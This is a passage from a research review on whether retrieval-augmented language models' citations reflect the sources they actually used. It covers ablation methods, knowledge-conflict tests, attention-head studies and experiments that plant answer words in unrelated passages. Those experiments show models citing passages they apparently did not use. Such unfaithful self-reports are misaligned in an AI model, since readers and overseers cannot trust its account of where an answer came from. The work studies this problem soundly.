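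For each of 2,000 examples, the researchers removed random parts of the input 32 times. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted the resulting changes in the answer's probability. In one of their illustrations, the question is about the shortest field goal by Neil Rackers, a football kicker. The head with the highest coefficient attended to relevant numbers in the match report, while the head with the coefficient closest to zero attended to unrelated words.

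AT2 did about as well as ContextCite with many fresh removals for each answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average over all heads worked badly. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked nearly as well as those trained on the task at hand. AT2 gives better evidence about influence than *Reading Citations from Attention* does, because it learns from what happened when text was missing. But AT2 predicts removal effects by adding up separate scores, so it probably has the same trouble with duplicates as ContextCite.

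The methods differ greatly in cost, and in what their developers accept as success:

| Method | What counts as success | Model runs per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | None needed: the removal effect is the result | One for each passage, plus one with the full prompt |
| Exact Shapley values | A division that adds up to the passages' total effect | One for each subset (1,024 for ten passages) |
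| ContextCite | Predicting the effects of other removals | 32 or more |
| MIRAGE | Agreement with judgments of support | One with the passages and one without, plus a gradient calculation for each selected token |
| AT2 | Predicting the effects of removals | Less than half a run, after about 64,000 runs of training |

Training AT2 takes as much computation as using ContextCite on 2,000 answers. That is a lot for a researcher who wants to examine a few cases, but little for a company that answers millions of questions with the same model. A product could do ContextCite's 32 runs in parallel and reuse them for every statement in an answer, so it could wait to start them until a reader asks where a sentence came from.

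### A clean set of citations with other influences

*ProvenAI* compares a system's citations with the effects of removing retrieved documents. The test question, from the HotpotQA benchmark, was whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly identified both film directors as American, and its two citations matched the benchmark's reference evidence exactly. The researchers removed each of the ten retrieved documents one at a time and had the model answer again. One of the two cited documents fell below the threshold for influence. Seven documents that the model hadn't cited were above it, because removing them changed the answer's wording, its citations or both. *ProvenAI* suggests that passages about other American filmmakers may have strengthened the impression that these two were American.

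That explanation is plausible, but the measure is rough. The influence score gives 80% of its weight to the share of words that differ between the old and new answers and 20% to the change in citations, so it counts a paraphrase in the same way as a different fact. The threshold is normally the median score for the same question, so at least half of the documents pass it however little they matter. If there are ten documents, at least five pass, and the system allowed at most two citations, so the measure will label at least three uncited documents influential in almost any example.

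The ten scores in this case averaged 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so none of them can be much below 0.65. Removing even the "weak" cited document therefore changed a large part of the output, and that document was weak only compared with the others. The small model (3 billion parameters) probably phrased its answer differently whenever the prompt changed, since it is unlikely that nearly every document was crucial to a yes-or-no question about two people. The fixed-answer method would have shown whether "yes" became less probable, but the software that ran the model didn't provide token probabilities.

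This is also a single example, so there is no estimate of how often the pattern occurs. The researchers ran the system on 7,405 questions, but without the removals, which would have multiplied the cost about elevenfold. The example does show that a system can score perfectly on citing the expected documents even when the ranking by removal effect is very different.

### Is the removal effect the true explanation?

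One argument for using the removal effect as the standard for every other method is that an explanation of an answer should identify what caused it, and a cause makes a difference to what happens. If a passage led the model to write "Berlin", then "Berlin" should be less probable without the passage. Ablation tests this on the model itself, without relying on anyone's opinion about whether the passage looks relevant or on a theory of what attention weights mean. ContextCite and AT2 are both based on this argument.

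Removing a passage gives strong evidence of its influence when the effect is large. If deleting one lowers the probability of an answer from 0.95 to 0.05, the passage clearly influenced the answer, and a citation that left it out would omit something important. The planted instructions are cases of this kind.

Even a large effect needs careful interpretation, because the shortened prompt may be unusual. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of three sentences, "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie, which changes the meaning of the last sentence. Instructions can cause a larger distortion. In some of their experiments, the researchers told the model to say so if the context didn't contain the answer. A model that follows this instruction should decline to answer once the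 Berlin passage is removed, even if its weights hold the fact. The probability of "Berlin" then drops sharply, partly because the model is following the instruction.

Researchers also remove text in different ways. ContextCite deletes it, AT2 blocks the model's attention to it, and Yuan and colleagues covered it with gray boxes or replaced it with a marker. These methods could give different results for the same passage. A sensible precaution is to also remove irrelevant text of the same length and compare the effect. When Yuan and colleagues did this, 4–10% of the outcomes changed, far fewer than when they hid every copy of the fact. Removing a whole passage is probably safer than removing single sentences, since a search might well have returned one passage fewer.

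Removing a passage shows how the model's output would change without it, but doesn't show how the model used it. A passage might supply the word "Berlin", change how the model reads a later passage, or make the prompt look more like a question about geography. All three could produce the same fall in probability. Whether this matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. A shop that plans to change its returns policy only needs to predict what its assistant will tell customers. Experimenting on the input works well for this, although editing the policy would be a better test than deleting it. A reader who takes a citation to mean that the model got the claim from that page is making a claim about the process, which the removal effect supports only indirectly.

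The most serious objection is that a small effect doesn't show that the model didn't use the passage, because the model may use another source once the passage is removed. If that source is a second passage, an experimenter can remove both, but she can't remove what the model learned in training by editing the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite can give a supporting passage a low score if the model already learned the fact in training. As with Wallat and colleagues' condition about altered passages, the result would be the same if the model had used the passage and relied on its training only when the passage was missing. Removal is therefore least informative about well-known facts, for which a model least needs the sources it cites.

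## Telling a retrieved answer from a remembered one

An experimenter can edit the passages in a prompt to contradict a fact stored in a model's weights, though she can't delete the fact itself this way. If she changes "Berlin" to "Munich" everywhere in the prompt, the edited text and the model's parametric memory support different answers. Most of the evidence on how often models answer from memory despite having passages in the prompt comes from tests like this.

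A citation is misleading if the answer came from the model's memory. Readers assume the answer is as current and reliable as the cited page, but a remembered answer is only as current as the training data, and it might have come from a much less reliable page.

### The memorization ratio

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5 models to answer NaturalQuestions with one retrieved passage per question. They then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a different entity. When they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the US declaration of war in 1917 and asked who the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany".

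They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. After the edit, they counted the share of original answers, p_o, and the share of substituted answers, p_s, and combined them in a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The model gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time, so the ratio was 17/64, or about 27%. The ratio excludes the other 36% of its answers, which were neither.

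The 27% applies to test questions whose answers were also answers to training questions. For questions with new answers, the ratio was only 1.5%. Much of what the model "remembered" therefore seems to have come from the question-and-answer training rather than from the general text used to pretrain T5. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Fusion-in-Decoder.

On questions with familiar answers, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

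### Better retrieval, less memory

Chen and colleagues thought that testing with a single passage was unrealistic, so they repeated the test with up to 100 passages and edited every one that mentioned the answer. The table gives the results as percentages of the tested questions.

| Model and questions | Passages | Original answer | Substitute | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
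| T5 (Longpre and colleagues), NaturalQuestions | 1 | 17 | 47 | 36 | 27 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, NaturalQuestions | 1 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| RAG model of Lewis and colleagues, NaturalQuestions | 5 | 11.6 | 63.7 | 24.7 | 15.3 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, NaturalQuestions | 100 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 33.1 | 3.6 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, TriviaQA | 1 | 20.6 | 38.6 | 40.8 | 34.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, TriviaQA | 100 | 4.9 | 52.6 | 42.5 | 8.5 |

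They attribute this to the quality of retrieval during training. With one passage per question, the passage contained the correct answer for only 48.5% of NaturalQuestions items, so training often rewarded the model for producing an answer that wasn't in the passage. With 100 passages, the answer was present for 88.7% of items, so the model could usually answer correctly by copying.

The number of passages used in testing seems to matter less. A model trained with 100 passages but tested with one had a ratio of 1.5% on NaturalQuestions, although on TriviaQA the same change raised the ratio from 8.5% to 13.3%. Longpre and colleagues had already found that training on less relevant passages made their model rely more on memory. When they added edited passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. How much a model relies on passages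 therefore depends partly on how developers train it.

Chen and colleagues also found that 3.4% of Fusion-in-Decoder's answers on NaturalQuestions and 6.2% on TriviaQA didn't appear in the retrieved passages, compared with 20.2% for the RAG model of Lewis and colleagues on NaturalQuestions. A correctly remembered answer will usually be in the passages too, so the 3.4% is closer to a minimum than an estimate of how many answers come from memory.

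The answers that were neither the original nor the substitute are also a problem for the ratio. They accounted for a third of the NaturalQuestions cases with 100 passages, and some of them may have come from the weights. Longpre and colleagues read 40 such answers from their own experiment and found that in nearly half, the model had made up something that wasn't in the passage. For example, when the edited passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". The correct translation is "the crazy chicken", so the weights apparently supplied a vague memory of it. Other answers were harmless, such as "Amsterdam" where the edited passage said "New Amsterdam". A memorization ratio of 3.6% therefore shows that the model rarely repeated its original answer, but its weights may have contributed more often than that.

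In another experiment, Chen and colleagues left the answer in the text but changed the meaning of the sentence containing it. For example, they changed "The 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". Fusion-in-Decoder should then have stopped answering "1995", but with 100 passages it still gave the original answer 71% of the time when the edits covered every sentence containing it, and 87% of the time when they missed some.

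The model more likely picked out a date that fitted the question, and made little use of the rest of the sentence, than recalled the answer from memory. When the researchers replaced the answer itself, the model almost never gave the original. If it did pick out the date this way, the passage influenced the answer while contradicting it, which makes the passage a very poor citation.

### What an edit can prove

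In these tests, the model answered "Berlin" with the original passage and "Munich" with the edited one. Only the passage changed, so the answer depends on what the passage states. By this argument, the model must also have taken its ordinary answer, "Berlin", from the original passage.

The last step doesn't follow. Two models could both have memorized that Berlin is Germany's capital but use the passage differently. The first copies its answer from the passage whenever it can and uses memory only when the passage doesn't have one. The second answers from memory unless the passage contradicts it, in which case it uses the passage's answer. Both answer "Berlin" with the original passage, "Munich" with the edited one, and "Berlin" with no passage, so neither editing nor removing the passage would reveal that the second model post-rationalizes every time it cites the original.

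The main objection to using conflict tests as evidence about citations is that the experimenter creates a disagreement between the model's memory and the passage, while post-rationalization happens when the two agree. Editing the passage establishes that the model would have changed its answer if the passage had said otherwise, but not that it took the original answer from the passage.

The inference can also fail in the other direction, because a model that keeps answering "Germany" may have read the answer from the original passage and then rejected the edited one because a US declaration of war on Taiwan in 1917 makes no sense. Longpre and colleagues found signs of this with deliberately nonsensical edits. When they replaced a date or number with the name of a person, place or organization, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training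 data.

The choice of questions limits the evidence further. Both teams kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly and whose answer was a name, date or number. In Chen and colleagues' study, these filters removed 70–80% of NaturalQuestions items and about 60% of TriviaQA items. The results therefore don't cover wrong answers, which are usually the ones whose source an engineer most wants to know.

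The filter also doesn't check whether the model could give the answer without the passage. If it couldn't, there was no conflict, and following the edited text was the only reasonable way to answer. A low memorization ratio can therefore mean either that the model favors passages over memorized answers or that it hadn't memorized the answers.

In one comparison that used no edits, Chen and colleagues trained a T5 model on the same questions without passages and compared its answers with those of Fusion-in-Decoder. On NaturalQuestions, 71% of the answers differed. The passages probably caused most of these differences, although the two models also had different weights and some answers may have differed only in wording. The other 29% are the concern, because Fusion-in-Decoder might have produced them from memory alone.

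### How newer models settle a conflict

Chen and colleagues warned that memorization might not stay rare in models that know much more. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five such models on 450 questions about films, books, people and similar subjects. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, but the tests are simple. Each model answered a question without help, then answered it again after reading one sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer, such as the wrong director of a film.

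In another version, the model's first answer stayed in the conversation and a "new source" then contradicted it. On a subset of 100 questions, the prompt instructed the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

| Model | Correct without a document | Followed the false sentence | Followed it after giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
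|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

By default, these models nearly always follow a document that contradicts them, despite their much larger memories. But they answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document, so for many questions the false sentence had no correct memory to override.

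For some models, it doesn't matter much whether their earlier answer was correct. In a version where the prompt simply reminded the model of that answer, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the answer had been correct and 98.3% when it had been wrong. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 56.6% and 83.0%.

The last column matters most for citations. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the document on every one of the same 100 questions. When it told them to use their own knowledge, Claude and GPT-5.5 almost never followed the document. Their remembered answers were evidently still available with a document present, and an instruction was enough to bring them back. If memory is still available when a model follows a document that contradicts it, it is presumably also available when the document agrees, and then the output doesn't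 show which one the model used.

Better-known facts were also harder to override. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95.3% of the most obscure items but only 71.7% of the most popular.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, got much more varied results from 31 open models, including small and old ones. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the remembered answer to 30% of the questions about capitals. As in the 2021 experiments, larger models tended to rely more on memory, although the strength of this trend varied a good deal by model family.

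Small changes to the prompt had large effects. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the rate of remembered answers by 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives the maximum effect of wording as 80). In Pythia-2.8B, an older model, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised how often the model followed the statement from 29% to 93%. Similar paragraphs lowered this rate in some other models.

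Training after the initial stage also changed the rate of remembered answers, but not in a consistent direction. Averaged across six kinds of fact, it lowered the rate by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-trained versions of Ministral-3. A rate from one of these studies therefore can't be assumed to apply to a product with a different prompt, even if the product uses the same model.

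Fouilhé and colleagues also asked each model for the facts without a false statement in the prompt. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights couldn't name the author of any book in the test. They hardly ever gave a remembered author when the prompt named a false one, because they hadn't memorized the right answer. A conflict test needs this check for every question before a low memorization ratio can show that a model answers from the text even when it remembers something else.

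### Heads that copy and heads that recall

If we can't tell from a model's output whether it copied an answer or recalled it, we might be able to tell from its internal computation. The best-known attempt to do this uses Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads, which came up earlier as support for citations based on attention. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) explains how Wu and colleagues find these heads. They hide a sentence containing the answer to a question in a long text, then ask the model the question. A head counts as copying an answer token if, while the model produces that token, the head gives its highest attention to the same token in the hidden sentence. The head's score is the fraction of the answer's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies three of four tokens scores 0.75.

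Retrieval heads typically make up under 5% of all attention heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes that disabling other heads doesn't cause the same loss of accuracy on long inputs.

The score can miss heads that help the model paraphrase a passage or reason from it. Different methods also identify different heads. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) compared retrieval heads with heads chosen for directing attention to relevant text, and in a small Llama model only 5 of the top 20 appeared in both groups.

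Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for both sides of the distinction in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. Their method starts from the model's score for the answer and works backward through the layers, dividing the score among the components that produced it. They measured how much each attention head contributed in two situations:

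- the passage contained a false answer and the model gave it;
- there was no passage and the model answered correctly from memory.

They subtracted each head's average contribution in the second situation from its average in the first. They called the 100 heads with the highest results "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric heads".

To check that these heads mattered, the researchers disabled them. In Llama, disabling 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered recall (how much of the correct answer appears in the response) by 14–64%, depending on the test, and disabling 100 lowered it by 44–69%. Disabling random heads had almost no effect. The researchers identified the heads using one set of questions, but disabling them had similar effects on another, so the heads weren't specific to the first set.

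In some of these tests, the passage contained the true answer, so it could agree with the model's memory. When the model had a passage, disabling the parametric heads had little effect on its answers, but disabling the in-context heads had a large effect. This is some of the better evidence that models read their answers from correct passages.

This test has two weaknesses, though. When the parametric heads are disabled, the passage can make up for their loss, so a small effect doesn't show that the model wasn't using them before. The in-context heads also do more than copy from the passage. Disabling them hurt the model's performance even when there was no passage, probably because some of them help process the question. Part of the large effect may therefore come from the model no longer processing the question correctly.

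Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, challenge the idea that a head has a fixed role. They switched off single heads in Gemma-2b while it answered questions about capitals. They first used prompts with one sentence stating a false answer, and listed the four heads whose removal most increased that answer's probability. They then replaced the sentence with a fluent paragraph arguing for the same false answer. Removing two of the four heads now lowered its probability, by 0.17 and 0.13, so heads that had favored memory now favored the passage.

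The effects of intervening on different components were also not additive. With the persuasive paragraph in the prompt, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the three most helpful components raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry information from the passage and from memory at the same time, and that what a head does depends on its input from earlier layers.

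This makes it risky to apply the labels when memory and passage agree. Kahardipraja and colleagues identified the heads by comparing prompts whose passage conflicted with memory to questions that had no passage. Agreement is a third situation, in which the same head might behave differently. They also used these heads to trace the sources of answers in retrieval-augmented models, but they describe those results as preliminary.

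### Facts the model can't have learned

Researchers could test such a method on answers whose source they already know, such as facts that are absent from the training data. Fouilhé and colleagues mention the 2026 World Cup final, in which Spain beat Argentina. A model whose training data ended before the match can't have learned the result. It might guess "Spain", so a better question would ask for something hard to guess, such as the attendance. If the model gets this right only when its prompt includes a match report, researchers can conclude that the answer came from the report without having to create a conflict.

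On its own, this test identifies the source only when the model has no answer in memory, so it can't settle the question about Berlin. But it would provide examples of reading, and examples of recall are easy to get by asking for well-known facts without a passage. Researchers could use both to build a detector from the activity of the heads, then apply it to a question about Berlin with the Berlin article in the prompt. Given what Li and colleagues found, they would still need to check that the detector works when both sources are present.

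A stronger check would be to train two copies of a small model on the same text, but add a set of invented facts to the training data of only one. Both models would then answer questions about those facts, given a passage that states them. The model that wasn't trained on the facts has to get its answers from the passage. If the other model's heads behave in the same way, it is probably using the passage too. If its copying heads contribute much less, it is probably answering from memory and would be citing a passage it didn't need.

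None of the experiments described above makes this comparison. Longpre and colleagues came close by separating familiar answers from new ones, but they measured the difference through contradictory edits, and an answer that was new in question-answering training could still have appeared in T5's earlier training text. Jeripity Venkata cites work from 2025 on how repetition and inconsistency in training data affect whether models rely on memory or context. According to that summary, models preferred memory for facts they held with high confidence and the prompt for new ones. This also describes how models choose between the two.

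The comparison might also show that the answer has no single source. If the copying heads and the recall heads both raise the probability of "Berlin", and either set alone would have been enough, the answer is overdetermined inside the model. A citation to the Berlin article would then accurately describe the copying but leave out the recall, which a label such as "model memory" would cover.

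## Whether the citations a model writes report what it used

Ablations, edits and attention scores measure a passage's influence without relying on the model's own account. Many RAG systems instead have the model cite passages as it answers, usually with a bracketed number after a sentence. If the number is meant to show where the sentence came from, it is a self-report, and nothing guarantees that it's accurate. Wallat and colleagues group such citations with the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before an answer. They point to research in which reasoning models used information to reach an answer but left it out of their written reasoning.

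A model could report its sources correctly in two ways. Its vectors might keep some trace of where "Berlin" came from, and that trace might determine which citation number it writes. Or the model might write "Berlin" and then cite whichever passage looks most like the sentence. The second method would often give the right passage, because the passage that most resembles the answer is usually the one that supplied it. It fails when a different passage resembles the answer more closely, which an experimenter can arrange by copying words from the answer into the wrong passage.

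### Planting the answer's words

Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They used 1,444 questions from NaturalQuestions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. Cohere's prompt template has the model list the relevant passages, list the ones to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write an answer with citations attached to particular words. Each cited span is typically about four tokens long and can carry several citations.

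One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address that broke off mid-sentence, with the words "Carl Weathers" inserted at the end. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

Besides random passages like this one, the researchers altered passages the model had listed as relevant but never cited and passages it had cited for a different statement. They then looked for the original statement in the new answer and checked whether the model cited the altered passage for it.

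| Altered passage | Cases | Statement found again | Altered passage cited | Share of cases with the statement | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |

The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The 57% is the share of rigged cases in which the model cited the rigged passage. It doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, since ordinary passages don't have words from the answer pasted onto them. In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its two original citations, which may well have been faithful.

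Command R+ also lists the passages it will cite before it writes any answer. In the unaltered runs, only 12 of about 1,430 answers cited a passage that wasn't on this list. So the planted words probably had their effect while the model was making the list, earlier than the term "post-rationalization" implies. The model might still have settled on an answer internally by then.

Another 522 answers cited fewer passages than the model had listed. Wallat and colleagues take this mismatch as further reason to doubt that the citations are faithful. I find this argument weak, because the citations are more accurate when the model leaves out a passage it didn't need.

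### A run without the planted words

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and four sets of about 500 questions. They prompted the model to use only the five passages supplied, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. They planted the four consecutive words from the cited sentence that had the most letters in total.

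In one case, a model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

Their main addition was a control run, which uses the same prompt without the planted words. Without it, an experimenter can't tell how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. If the retriever returned a passage and the model didn't cite it, the model would never cite it in the control, because deleting the planted words restores the original prompt and the model, which always picks the most probable token, produces the original answer again. Random passages needed a separate control run, because swapping in a passage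 from another question changes the prompt even before any words are planted. Across all the models they tested, the models cited the swapped-in passage without planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The table shows the effect of planting for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percentage points after subtracting the control. All four datasets test question answering, and NQ is NaturalQuestions.

| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited | Random | Cited for another sentence |
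|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 10.6 |

The last column is less reliable than the others. Outside RAGTruth it covers only 61 to 123 sentences per dataset, from very few questions.

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the first column as roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but including QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia, makes the combined figure 145 of 1,123 sentences, closer to one in eight. The rate was far lower on RAGTruth, which uses web pages and has longer answers, and the experiment can't show which of these differences was responsible. Khan and Bhuyan sensibly warn against quoting a rate from one dataset as a property of a model.

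### Why 57% and 14% don't compare

For relevant but uncited passages on NaturalQuestions, one paper reports a figure of 57% and the other 14%. The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect this figure, so the difference doesn't show that the control removed most of the original effect or that citations have become more faithful.

The two experiments used different models, passages and planted words. Wallat and colleagues altered passages that Command R+ had listed as relevant, whereas Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that their model hadn't cited. Wallat and colleagues planted the exact words to which the model had attached a citation, which were often the answer itself. Khan and Bhuyan planted four words chosen for their length, which may or may not include the answer.

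The number of citations allowed probably matters more. Command R+ cited about three passages per statement, so it could cite the altered passage alongside the others. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only in place of the original.

Scoring also accounts for part of the gap. Wallat and colleagues discarded the roughly one-third of cases in which the original statement didn't reappear. Khan and Bhuyan kept every case, and matched an old sentence with a new one if they shared at least 30% of all the distinct words in the two. Including every case lowers Wallat and colleagues' 57% to 39%, which is a fairer comparison with 14%, though the other differences remain.

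Some of Khan and Bhuyan's criticism of the original scoring doesn't hold up. They object that Wallat and colleagues reported raw rates without a control, but for relevant, uncited passages Khan and Bhuyan's own control is zero by construction. It would be zero for Command R+ too if that model, like theirs, always picked the most probable token. If Command R+ sampled tokens at random, a rerun alone could change some citations, and the 57% would be somewhat too high.

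They also show that a raw rate can be meaningless for passages the model already cites for another sentence. When they counted any citation of the altered passage anywhere in the answer, the rates were 79–90%, but the control rate was 100% because they had selected passages that the original answer cited. This problem doesn't affect the original 55%, because Wallat and colleagues counted a citation only if the model attached it to the statement whose words they had planted. When Khan and Bhuyan scored their own cases in a similar way, the effect was positive on all four datasets, as the table shows.

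Their objection to discarding cases is partly right. They found that the four chosen words reappeared in 60–74% of answers with nothing planted, so finding them again isn't evidence that planting had an effect. But Wallat and colleagues didn't use it as evidence. They filtered cases because their condition for a faithful citation applies only when the answer stays the same, and they needed the same statement in both answers to compare its citations. The 57% is therefore a rate for stable answers only, and planting may have helped to keep some of those answers stable.

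The control matters most for the random passages. Command R+ gives many citations, and it might occasionally have cited an unrelated sixth passage even without any planted words. Qwen's 0.2% doesn't rule this out for a model that can attach several citations to one statement.

### From a moved citation to a remembered answer

To conclude from the Heath Ledger example that the model post-rationalized, one has to accept all of the following:

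1. The model made the same claim before and after the edit.
2. The planted words caused the citation to move.
3. The cartoon passage didn't support the claim.
4. The cartoon passage played no part in producing the second answer.
5. The model had chosen its first citation by the same sort of word matching.
6. The first answer came from the model's memory.

The control shows that planting caused the citation to move, and matching the statements makes it likely that the claim stayed the same, although a 30% word overlap is a loose standard. The new citation is unfaithful if the cartoon passage gave no support or had no influence, but any broader conclusion is harder to defend.

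Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the planted words might count as support for the answer. "Heath Ledger plays the", attached to a passage about the Joker, comes close to stating it. Their prompt told the model to answer from the passages, so the model may have been following that instruction when it cited a passage that now contained the claim's words. They haven't checked any of the flagged cases by hand to see how often this explains the citation. For 37% of the NQ questions, all five passages came from a single document, so an uncited passage could easily be about the right subject.

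I think partial support explains some of the moved citations, but probably not most of them. A random passage retrieved for another question should offer little support apart from the planted words, yet about half to three quarters of the effect remained with such passages. Nixon's address also isn't a credible source on the cast of *Rocky*.

**The answer may still have come from a passage.** A model could read "Heath Ledger" in the passage about him, write the sentence, and then choose a citation by matching words. The citation would be unfaithful even though the answer came from retrieval. Neither experiment rules this out, because neither tested whether the model could answer the questions without passages.

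Wallat and colleagues ran another test that bears on this, although they designed it to check whether the altered passages contained enough information to produce the answer. They took the cases in which the model had cited an altered passage and asked the question again with only that passage in the prompt. The model repeated its original statement in 14–21% of cases, compared with about 30–40% when the prompt contained the passages it had originally cited for that statement.

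They had expected almost no recoveries from the altered passages, and they suggest that the model may have answered from memory in some of these cases. But if memory had been the usual source of the original answers, the model should have given the same answers with a useless passage in the prompt, and mostly it didn't. This counts against most of the cited altered passages having been attached to remembered answers, though not decisively, because a model trained to rely on documents might withhold an answer when the only document is about something else. The method also missed many answers even with good passages.

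A better test would first ask every question without passages, to find which ones the models can answer from memory. If models post-rationalize, planting should move citations more often on those questions. If the rate is the same on questions they can't answer, word matching is a general weakness in how they cite and has little to do with memory.

The edit changes the run that the experiment is supposed to explain, which is a problem for the other two premises. Khan and Bhuyan say that the planted words made the model cite a source it hadn't used, but they didn't measure use. If the model copied "Heath Ledger" from the cartoon passage in the edited run, the moved citation would correctly report the source it used, and would fail only because that passage doesn't support the answer. A fixed-answer ablation of the planted words would help settle this, although the usual warning about duplicates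 applies.

The edited run also doesn't show how the model chose its citation in the original run. The model might rely on word matching only when two passages both look plausible. On NQ, the citation stayed the same after planting for 86% of sentences. Some of those citations could also have come from word matching, since the original passage contains many of the sentence's words too, but the test can't identify which ones.

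Position might also affect citations. Command R+ cited the first passage more than twice as often as the fifth, but this may only reflect relevance, because Wallat and colleagues put the most relevant passages first. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) also reports a bias toward citing documents near the start of the prompt. Khan and Bhuyan always planted their words at the end of a passage, and they note that this mixes the effect of the words with any preference for that position.

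The planting tests still show that a few words can change which source a model cites without changing its answer. This is already a problem for readers who take a citation as a record of where the answer came from. But calling the behavior post-rationalization adds a claim about memory that the experiments didn't test.

### Agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to search and answer well improves its citations. They tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, software rewards the model when its final answer matches a known correct one. Because all three agents started from the same model, differences between them and that model should come from the extra training.

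The figures are the effect of planting in retrieved but uncited passages, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents did clearly better than the base model. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, though only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. This is roughly what one would expect, because in training an agent gets the full reward for a right answer even if it cites the wrong passage.

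The experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. Khan and Bhuyan calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, which is half of the 14% rate. They also switched off the agents' own searching so that every model would read the same five passages. The results therefore don't cover agents that choose their own sources. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

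The proposed remedy is to use the planting test during training and penalize a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would take little extra compute, since it needs no second model as a judge. But it might only teach the model to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage, and a model that answered from memory and chose its citations carefully would never be penalized.

### Swapping activations between two runs

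The planting tests use only a model's text, while *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, June 2026) examines which parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct determine whether it writes a citation. Van Dort and Heuss paired each short factual question with one document, either relevant or irrelevant. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the relevant document was the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The irrelevant one was a sentence of the same form about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

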